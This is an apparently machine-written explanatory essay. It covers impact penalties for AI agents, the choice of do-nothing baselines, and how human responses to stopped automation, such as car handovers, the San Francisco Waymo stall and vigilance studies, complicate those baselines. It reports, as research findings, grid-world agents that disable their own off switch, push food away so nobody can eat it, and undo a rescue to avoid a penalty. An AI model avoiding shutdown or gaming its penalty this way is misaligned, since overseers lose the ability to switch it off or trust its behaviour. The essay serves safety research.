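# How people respond when an automated system stops acting, and what this means for AI impact penalties

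## The idle baseline and the people in it

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such an agent has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who did much of the early work on the problem, gave the usual example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent whose objective is to cross a room will smash a vase in its path, even if it could have gone around. Researchers call such damage a side effect. Designers cannot list in advance everything an agent should avoid damaging, so they hope a general penalty for changing things will protect whatever they leave out.

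An impact penalty measures change against a baseline state or course of events, which in most proposals is the world in which the agent does nothing. That world is easy to picture for a robot crossing a room, but much harder for a system that people depend on, because what happens after the system stops is largely up to them. They may not notice, they may step in late, or they may find that they no longer know how to do the job. Computing an impact penalty for such a system therefore requires forecasting human behaviour first.

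### Reward minus impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down as U = u − μR. Here u is the AI's ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much the impact matters. They wanted a ceiling on u and none on R, so that no success at the task could pay for unlimited disruption. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this into a reward that an agent receives at every time step t:

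total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term, r, is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The state s′ is the baseline. The deviation measure, d, converts the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, and β scales the penalty. With a sensible β, an agent can still make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

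Designers choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and it can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so letting the person eat it counts as a departure. Under the two more refined deviation measures they tested, an agent penalised for such departures pushed the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time, so here the penalty caused the bad behaviour, which they call interference.

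The remedy is to use a baseline that also changes over time. This requires a noop, or "do nothing" action, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the noop at every step since the start of the episode (one run of the task). The person eats the sushi in that world, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen, and in the tests it no longer interfered.

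A vase on another conveyor belt exposed a different fault. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the vase being intact. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. This behavior is called offsetting, and several of the tested penalties produced it when used with the initial inaction baseline.

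*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off the belt, so there is nothing to offset. Doing nothing also always carries a penalty of exactly zero, which is more worrying when the example involves a car.

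A one-step comparison misses slow harm, though. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent keeps doing nothing. They run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized for the difference when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time step. Krakovna and colleagues used a discounted sum over all later steps, so that harm occurring after any one step would still count.

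This work did not settle which baseline to use. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) pointed out that under a stepwise baseline, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it again, because once the door is open, the default is for it to stay open. She had come to prefer a baseline closer to initial inaction, with a better task reward to deal with the vase. A year later she said on the AXRP podcast that all the current proposals had downsides and that there might be no good answer.

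Researchers still use the approach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action baseline as the typical choice in work on side effects. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies it to software agents that touch ledgers, databases and production systems. An action has a side effect if its result differs from that of a no-op, which a contract fixes beforehand so that the operator cannot choose a flattering comparison afterwards. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a simpler penalty, applied directly to language-model agents for favours that harm an absent team. Harm among the favours that were traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is the same trade-off between safety and usefulness that β controls.

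### Counting losses or counting changes

The deviation measures relevant here compare how much an agent could still achieve from two states, s and s′. V(s) is the value of state s by some yardstick. Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, has one yardstick for every state, which is how easily the agent can get there from s. Attainable utility, introduced by Turner and colleagues, uses a set of reward functions, possibly random ones, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s under each. Both measures take the difference V(s′) − V(s) for every yardstick and average over the yardsticks. The designer must also choose how to treat the sign of each difference.

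A truncated measure, max(V(s′) − V(s), 0), penalizes only losses relative to the baseline. An absolute measure, |V(s′) − V(s)|, penalizes every change, including improvements.

Turner and colleagues argued for penalizing an agent's gains as well as its losses because doing nothing may lead to shutdown. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so an agent that avoids shutdown gains a great deal by comparison. A truncated measure, which penalizes only losses, ignores that gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent could disable its own off switch, using the initial inaction baseline. The agent disabled the switch under the truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions, which also penalize gains. However, an absolute measure also discourages unexpected improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021),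 in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an agent running a chemical plant that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. An impact penalty would push the agent not to capture it.

### Who is holding the wheel?

In these experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect model of what a noop would lead to. The person at the end of the sushi belt eats whatever arrives and doesn't react to the agent. Turner and colleagues wanted their stepwise baseline to allow for the responses of other agents "such as humans", but nobody in their test worlds takes over the agent's work when it stops, as people outside a grid world often do or try to do.

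Lindner and colleagues observe that if an agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably ends in a crash. With a stepwise baseline, this problem arises at every step of the drive, because each action is compared with doing nothing. The initial inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the episode began when the agent took over a moving car from a human driver. They conclude that a baseline ought to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna treats it as a description of what happens by default.

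How the crash distorts the penalty depends on the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road where a noop at any point causes a crash. A truncated measure penalizes only losses relative to the baseline, and hardly anything counts as a loss compared with a wreck. An agent that spills coffee in the car therefore gets no penalty, because the coffee would have ended up on the floor anyway. An absolute measure penalizes the agent for every metre it stays on the road, since an undamaged car is a large departure from a wrecked one. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) noted in a footnote to *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent with a stepwise baseline might conclude that the least disruptive course is to let go of the wheel.

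All of these examples rest on the unstated assumption that nobody else in the car takes the wheel. That is reasonable if the car is empty, but if a licensed driver is in the front seat, the state of the world ten seconds after the noop depends on that driver, and a crash is one of several possible outcomes.

The same difficulty came up in a forum discussion of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020). Krakovna had argued that the natural way to measure one person's impact on another is to compare it with the first person doing nothing. If somebody steps on your foot on a crowded bus, you compare that with the same ride in which they stand still. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who had appeared on the episode, agreed about the bus and then applied the rule to traffic. A stepwise baseline would compare the world with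 one in which all the other drivers go comatose, causing accidents everywhere and an enormous jam. By that measure, every driver who carries on driving has a huge impact on you. Shah suggested that people instead judge impact against what they expected the other party to do, so that ordinary driving has roughly no impact and passing out at the wheel has a lot.

Krakovna conceded that the stepwise form had problems, but replied that the initial inaction baseline compares with the other driver never having left the garage, rather than falling asleep at the wheel. She also said that "what people expected" is itself a counterfactual, and needs a lot of subjective information from the people concerned. Shah objected that it is unclear when a human's "episode" starts. He added that if nobody else ever leaves home, the roads are permanently empty, so you would constantly suffer the impact of not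 being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. But he said his expectation baseline described how people talk about impact, and that he had no firm view on which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe.

Both are right about the case they describe. The sleeping driver and the driver who stayed in the garage both do nothing, but in different ways, and a penalty can be very different depending on which one it uses as its baseline.

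### Switched off now, or never deployed

Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the signal's arrival, low impact means that the world given X is not too different from the world given not-X.

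Later work mostly replaced this baseline with one in which the agent is present and takes noops. In the comments under her 2020 post, Krakovna said that the "doing nothing" baseline can be seen as analogous to never deploying the agent. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The difference is more than slight for a system that people rely on.

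Suppose a hospital has used software to draw up its staff rota for three years. If it had never bought the software, a clerk would still be doing the rota by hand. If it switches the software off this morning, that clerk has long since moved to another job. If it leaves the software running but idle, the wards may wait until Friday for a rota that isn't coming. The software does equally little in all three cases, but the people are in very different positions.

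Krakovna said on AXRP that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it did nothing all along becomes more and more different from the actual one, until comparing the two hardly seems relevant. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that an agent trying to get back to that world could do severe harm, because people may by then have made decisions based on what it changed. They also see a problem with the alternative baseline, in which the agent stops acting from now on. If a task needs an unbroken sequence of actions and sudden interruption is harmful, that baseline includes the harm of the interruption.

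People react even in the world where the AI is never deployed. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that if the signal failed to get through, the humans would question their probability estimates and "will likely just try turning it on again". They mention possible technical fixes but don't develop them. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is active, which would remove people's reactions to its existence from the comparison. That could work for an AI that answers one question and then goes away, but not for one that drives a car, because it can't be hidden from the person inside.

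### Three convenient assumptions

A designer who does not want to study human behaviour has three easy ways to fill in the missing part of the baseline.

One assumption is that people do nothing when the system stops acting. The highway crash example depends on this assumption, which is doubtful wherever someone has working controls and a reason to pay attention.

Another assumption is that people take over at once and perfectly. This cannot hold in general, because people need time to notice and then to act, and a startled person may do the wrong thing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that assumes something close to this. There the agent can hand any decision to a human, and the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. But a human who makes every decision is at work the whole time, which is very different from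 getting the wheel back after an hour of looking out of the window.

The last is that people behave as if the system had never existed. They may not be able to, because they have arranged their work around the system and may have lost some of the skill it replaced.

With inaction rollouts, a designer cannot find the range of possible penalties by computing the penalty only under the best and worst assumptions about how people will respond. Suppose an agent accelerates a car towards a bend, and the designer compares a future in which it accelerates and then goes idle with one in which it goes idle straight away. If nobody ever takes the wheel, the car leaves the road in both futures, so the acceleration looks nearly harmless. It looks the same if a perfect driver takes over instantly, because the car then gets round the bend in both. The penalty is large only if the designer assumes an ordinary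 driver, who could have saved the slower car but cannot save the faster one.

So the baseline needs a human response model, a set of assumed probabilities for what people do after the system stops and when they do it. The baseline then becomes a spread of possible worlds, which is harder to work with. Wainwright and Eckersley faced a similar problem in SafeLife, a grid world with partly random dynamics. Instead of using a single do-nothing state, they compared a thousand states sampled from a do-nothing run with a thousand from a run in which the agent had acted.

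Krakovna explained on AXRP why averaging over the possibilities can go wrong when the random element is a person. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will walk in and eat the sushi. If that person was going to come, the agent should leave the dish for them. If not, an agent that destroys the dish has caused a side effect and should be penalized. The right comparison is with the particular world that would have come about, not with an average of the two. In a simulator, the designer can fix the random seed and replay the same visitor. Krakovna did not find that very satisfying, because it is unclear what would replace the seed in the real world.

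## Deciding what "the system stops" means

People respond to a particular event, so a model of their response has to start by describing that event. A driver who hears an alarm ten seconds before lane-keeping shuts off faces a different problem from one who gets no warning. The noop is precise enough for a grid world, but it leaves much unspecified once the agent is connected to machinery.

### Four ways of doing nothing

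An agent can do nothing by sending no command, leaving its last command in force, switching off, or passing control to a built-in fallback. The table shows roughly what each would mean for four systems. The aircraft is trimmed, meaning its controls are set so that it holds its speed and attitude without further input.

| System | No new command | Last command held | Switched off | Built-in fallback |
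|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car | Steering straightens, car slows, and it leaves the lane at the next bend | Car keeps its speed and curve, and leaves the lane when the road bends differently | Same path as with no command, but an indicator shows that the system is off | Car alerts the driver, then brakes to a halt |
| Autopilot in a trimmed aircraft | Aircraft flies on, drifting slowly off course | Much the same in level flight, but an aircraft rolling into a turn keeps rolling | Aircraft flies on, usually after a disconnect warning | Autopilot drops to a simpler mode, such as holding the wings level |
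| Cleaning robot | Robot stops where it is | Robot drives on until it hits something | Robot stops and no longer answers its app | Robot returns to its dock |
| Software agent halfway through a job | Job stays half done, with files still locked | Agent repeats its last call, perhaps paying an invoice twice | Agent loses whatever it held in memory | Agent undoes the unfinished changes or leaves a note for a person |

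The car and the aircraft differ mainly in their time budget, which is the time available before harm occurs if nobody acts. A crew in calm cruising flight may have a minute or more before anything needs correcting, while a driver entering a bend may have a second or two.

Even "no command" is an incomplete description, because some motors hold their last position when commands stop arriving and others go slack. The modeller has to find out which happens, and can't learn this from the agent's list of actions.

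For systems that produce text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the do-nothing output. That is precise, but a person who gets a blank reply will probably ask again. An empty output can also do harm if the agent stops partway through a task, such as moving a company's records when it has deleted the old copies of half of them. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot that jumps. If the model assumes the robot does nothing after take-off, the robot can't prepare to land, so every jump looks like a fall.

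If a system has a built-in fallback, "doing nothing" can still involve acting. A car that brakes to a halt, for example, is still driving. Some designers would make the fallback the baseline for that reason, but then the modeller has to predict how people respond to it, including the drivers behind.

### Warning, duration and who is there

In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener describe three types of handover from an automated car to its driver: scheduled, imminent and driver-initiated. A scheduled handover happens at a point known in advance, such as a motorway exit. The three researchers complain that research has concentrated on emergencies, even though a car that drives itself only on motorways has a scheduled change of control at least twice per trip.

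Their categories cover only handovers that the driver knows about. An impact penalty also has to account for silent failures, in which the system stops without announcing it. Stops therefore fall into three groups: silent, announced as they happen, and announced in advance. In the last two, the announcement is a takeover request, a signal to resume control. After a silent failure, the driver has to work out from the car's behaviour that something is wrong, which uses up some of the time budget.

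Wintersberger and colleagues also break the handover into phases. The driver perceives the request, then stops any other activity, such as by putting down a phone or food or, in some future cars, turning their seat round. They have "sufficient" control once they are physically able to steer and brake, and "full" control only when they also understand the traffic around them. Most studies measure the first physical reaction. A response model that treats this reaction as the end of the handover will assume too early that drivers are competent. The car can also release control gradually, though in most of the studies they reviewed it released control immediately.

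How people respond to a stop depends on how long they think it will last. If a car's steering commands pause for 0.1 seconds, nobody notices. If the system is off for the rest of the trip, the driver steers by hand. If a hospital's rota software is off for good, the hospital has to hire or train somebody. When an AI service that an office uses for paperwork goes down, the staff don't know whether to start typing or wait. An inaction rollout doesn't include these expectations, so the modeller has to add people's beliefs about when the system will come back.

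The remaining question is what job the people had before the stop:

- **Supervising.** The person is supposed to be watching already. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, carries UN Regulation 171 on driver-assistance systems of this kind, which perform only part of the driving.
- **On standby.** The person may do something else but must be ready to respond to a request.
- **Absent.** Nobody is at the controls, so any response comes from somewhere else.
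- **Unable.** Somebody is present but could never do the task by hand. No one can keep a quadcopter level by setting the speed of each motor separately.

The effect of a stop depends on both the person's role and the kind of warning they get. A stop without warning may be tolerable if an alert supervisor is watching the system, but disastrous if the person is on standby, because they were entitled to expect a signal.

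### Tenths of a second, tens of seconds

Suppose a driving agent chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. People need seconds to respond when it stops. A stepwise baseline contains only one noop, so it covers the first 0.1 seconds of a stop, before the person in the car can do anything. The next comparison starts again from a world in which the agent was just driving, so the baseline never includes the person's response, however long the trip. The penalty from a one-step comparison is therefore the same whether that person is alert, asleep or not in the car.

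The human response can only appear in the inaction rollouts, and only if the designer gives those later moments enough weight. Krakovna and colleagues compute the value of a rollout from state s as

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is s itself, sₖ is the state after k further noops, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Everything from step n onwards has a combined weight of γⁿ. If the driver first touches the wheel five seconds after the stop, n is 50. With γ = 0.9, the whole future from that moment on gets about 0.5% of the weight. With γ = 0.99 it gets about 61%. A designer could pick 0.9 because it worked in a grid world, where one step is one move, and end up with a penalty that hardly depends on the driver at all.

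For half the weight to fall after T seconds, with steps of Δ seconds, γ must equal 0.5^(Δ/T), which is about 0.993 when T is 10 and Δ is 0.1. Krakovna and colleagues use the same γ to discount the agent's task reward, so changing it also changes how far ahead the agent plans. A separate discount for the rollouts, set per second instead of per step, would be cleaner.

Turner and colleagues make their comparison at a single later step, which has a cruder form of the same problem. A step 20 noops away comes two seconds after the stop, when many drivers are still looking up.

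The model's state also has to include how long the alarm has been sounding, because the driver's next move depends on it. Krakovna and colleagues calculate rollouts with an inaction function, I(s), which gives the next state when the agent does nothing in state s. If s holds only the car's position and speed, the simulated driver starts reacting from scratch at every step and never takes the wheel.

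A rollout has to be long enough to cover any warning period, the time people take to respond, and the time the consequences take to settle. Wintersberger and colleagues point out that studies often report a minimum or mean response time, whereas safety depends on the slow drivers, so the maximum or a high percentile may matter more. A rollout that ends when the average driver takes over leaves out about half of the drivers, and those are the ones most likely to crash.

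The initial inaction baseline has less trouble with this because the mismatch is confined to the start of the episode. Twenty minutes into a trip, the people in that baseline have had twenty minutes to respond. By then, however, the baseline driver may be in a different town from the real driver.

Lindner and colleagues would have the agent follow its normal policy in the rollout from the actual state, so that the jumping robot can land, but they still consider inaction the logical choice for the baseline rollout. This solves the problem of the half-finished action but creates another where people depend on the agent, because they have to take over its work only in the baseline rollout. The difference between the two rollouts is then mostly the value of the whole service, which makes the effect of the latest action hard to isolate.

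### The stop that UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators have already specified the stop in detail for one kind of automated car. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h while the driver is on standby, on roads that have a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The 01 series of amendments, which contains the 130 km/h limit, came into force in January 2023.

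The system must monitor the driver as well as the road. It must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must begin a handover. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. So a modeller can assume that somebody is in the seat and probably awake, which is more than can be assumed for most baselines.

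The handover begins with a transition demand, the regulation's name for a takeover request. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The demand must come as soon as the system detects an unforeseen event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry, or a failure that stops it meeting the rules.

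The system keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. The driver gets a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and any film or game on the car's own displays shuts off. Within four seconds, the demand must escalate and include a vibration or similar physical warning. If the driver takes the wheel in response to the demand, the system must confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road, before it switches off.

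If the driver still hasn't taken control, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach a hard shoulder. Once the car has stopped, it must not move again without manual input.

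These figures give a minimum length for the rollout. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds covers about 360 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. To simulate a driver who never responds, a designer therefore needs at least 19 seconds, or 190 steps of 0.1 seconds, to reach the standstill, and more to include what happens to the stationary car on the motorway.

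The ten seconds are not guaranteed. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the manoeuvre may start at once, and the system need only try to make a safe handover possible. A fault that its self-checks miss may produce no demand. But the baseline in which the car simply stops steering on a highway describes a rare breakdown of an approved system rather than its usual way of stopping. Automatic emergency braking must stay on even when the system is off, so "off" does not mean every automatic function has stopped.

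These handover rules appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarizes four supplements up to 2025, on topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions the transition demand. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under No. 185 from No. 157.

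### When there is no driver to take over

A car built to Regulation 157 ends its fallback by stopping, and the rules leave the next move to a person. On 20 December 2025, many cars stood still in San Francisco with no driver to make that move.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at the junctions.

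Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly gave the number of stops as the number of cars, reporting more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo's count of stops overstates the problem at the lights, because it includes cars held up by congestion and other ordinary traffic. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo later told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had manually retrieved cars 62 times.

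Other road users had to respond first. Fortune (2025) reported that drivers swerved around cars that had stopped in the middle of junctions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a joint filing with the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Residents rang the city, and most of the incidents were reported through its non-emergency line. Meanwhile, police officers were directing traffic by hand at junctions.

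Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. The mayor contacted the company directly.

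When a stopped car is in the way, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it out of the way. The person who takes over is then an outsider with another job to do. Waymo knew of two cases that day in which first responders moved a car. The city had records of at least four and thinks it missed others because its crews were too busy to write everything down. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo and the city agreed at a hearing in March 2026 that the cars relied too much on first responders.

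Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. But suspending the service didn't clear the streets. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that tow-truck operators were removing cars for hours before rides resumed on Sunday afternoon.

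San Francisco's agencies admit that they can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Still, the episode shows two weaknesses in a baseline that considers one car at a time. First, the response slows as more systems stop together. A single car waiting for confirmation usually gets a prompt answer, but in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, so a surge of requests across a city creates a queue. Second, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could require moving particular cars first. A simulation of one idle Waymo in a fleet that otherwise drives normally will miss both effects.

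The other is the time scale. A one-minute rollout from a stopped Waymo contains only a stationary car with its hazard lights on and some annoyed drivers. At ten steps a second, the rollout would need 24,000 steps to include the 40-minute ambulance delay, and γ would have to be about 0.99997 for half the weight to fall after that point. Longer steps would make more sense once the car has stopped, because dispatchers and tow trucks take minutes to respond.

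Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they send fewer requests, and set up an alert for sudden surges. It has also tried stopping service in advance. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that Waymo had paused all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m. because of approaching storms, after its cars had added to traffic jams in the previous week's floods. Passengers had to find another way to travel, but the pause avoided the risk that firefighters would have to move stranded cars.

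## Whether people notice that they must act

San Francisco's stalled taxis were easy to notice because they were standing in the road. Many stops are harder to notice. When a driver-assistance system stops steering on a straight stretch, nothing looks different for several seconds, and even a driver who sees the car start to drift may wait for the system to correct it. So a human response model needs to include a probability that the person never responds, either because they miss the stop or because they see it but leave the system to deal with it.

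### Watching a clock for two hours

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long a shift an airborne radar operator should work. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth built a "Clock Test" in which people watched a six-inch pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Over a two-hour session, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause.

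One explanation is that people have so little to do that they get bored and their attention wanders, in which case anything that breaks the monotony should help. Another is that watching closely is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Experiments with simulated partly automated cars support the second explanation. Over a 40-minute drive, people got worse at spotting hazards the car might not handle, and they did worse still when they had more places to look and more events to judge. They also described the job as demanding and stressful, which is not how people usually describe a boring task.

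A third explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell a signal from its background from how much evidence they need before they report one. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, an ideal observer reports a signal only when the evidence favours it by more than (1 − p)/p to 1, where p is the prior probability of a signal. The evidence must favour a signal by more than 9 to 1 if one moment in ten contains one, and by more than 999 to 1 if one in a thousand does. People who gradually learn how rare the double steps are will therefore report fewer of them, even if their eyesight and concentration are as good as ever.

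These explanations imply different baselines. If attention declines over time, the modeller needs to know how long the person has been watching. If people adjust to how rarely the system stops, the modeller needs to know how often it has stopped before, and a very reliable agent is the worst case even if its supervisor has just started watching.

### When the machine catches most of the faults

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had one task and no help, people who supervise automation usually have other work, and the machine handles most problems by itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied that situation in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a flight simulation on a PC. In four half-hour sessions, each person steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the aircraft's systems.

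*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described an experiment of this design with 24 people. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main ones at a set level. The computer monitored four meters showing temperatures and pressures. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer moved off centre. If the computer detected the fault, it lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to see the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared.

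For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, with half of them having a computer that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block and the rest one that caught 9. For the other participants, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the steering and the fuel, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

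The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, people with the changeable computer caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant computer stayed low. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it. Surprisingly, whether the constant computer was the good one or the bad one made no significant difference.

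For the last 20 minutes of the fourth session, the researchers shut the automation off, which is very close to a noop. The person then had to handle all 16 faults in each block. The people who had worked with the constant computer improved but didn't reach the level of the others, even though they had 20 minutes to act and far more evidence of trouble than a single silent failure would provide.

The 1993 experiments also tested people who only had to watch the meters. These people detected the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The poor performance therefore came from having other tasks, not from difficulty reading the meters. An earlier air traffic control simulation also didn't find the expected drop in detection when a computer helped look for conflicts between aircraft. To predict well, a modeller therefore needs to know what else a system's supervisor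 is doing, as well as how reliable the system is.

The numbers don't transfer directly to a car or a hospital. Even the better computer missed two faults every ten minutes, far too many for a commercial product. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that the problem could persist at 99% reliability or above, but had not tested this.

### Is it wrong to check so rarely?

These researchers called the effect complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Checking a reliable system takes time from other tasks, so a sensible person will check it rarely and will sometimes miss a failure.

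A simple model makes the objection concrete. Suppose that each look costs c, failures arrive at a rate λ, and an unnoticed failure costs h per second. Someone who looks every T seconds pays c/T per second for looking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, which costs another λhT/2 per second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. A person who follows the formula and looks every 40 seconds will miss three quarters of faults that show for only ten seconds.

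This is a good objection to inferring complacency from a detection rate, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between the two groups. Both groups had the same average number of misses to catch, about 4.5 per block, so they would have looked equally often if they were following a rule that depends only on the average failure rate. Under the formula, people with the worse of the two constant computers should also have looked nearly twice as often as people with the better one, since it missed three and a half times as many faults. The results for those two computers did not differ significantly, though with 24 people spread over all the conditions, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Defenders of Moray and Inagaki could answer that changeable reliability is a good reason to look more often, because people don't know how reliable the computer is at the moment.

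*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares people's checking with the best possible schedule for a simulation of this kind. The best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people checked less well by this standard when the automation's reliability was constant and high. That counts against the idea that they were simply being efficient, but it doesn't establish complacency, because poor checking can come from looking at the wrong moments as well as from looking too seldom.

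A missed stop affects the baseline in the same way whether or not the person had good reasons for looking elsewhere. The dispute over those reasons matters when a modeller wants to apply a result to a new setting. If people decide sensibly how often to check the system, they will check more often when a failure could kill them, and laboratory figures will overstate how often drivers fail to notice a stop. But higher stakes may not help much if people have stopped questioning the machine.

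### More automation and harder falls

A separate debate is about how much of the job the machine does. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked systems by their degree of automation, from those that only filter information, to those that diagnose a problem, to those that choose an action and carry it out. It compared those ranks with people's performance using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. While the automation worked, people tended to perform better with more of it (average tau +0.51). In the nine experiments that measured performance after a complete breakdown, people tended to perform worse with more automation (tau −0.34).

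Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. It was strongest in experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. The tau after a breakdown was −0.90 for this comparison, but only six experiments made it, and not all of them measured a breakdown. An agent with an impact penalty normally chooses its own actions, so it belongs with the systems where people did worse after a breakdown.

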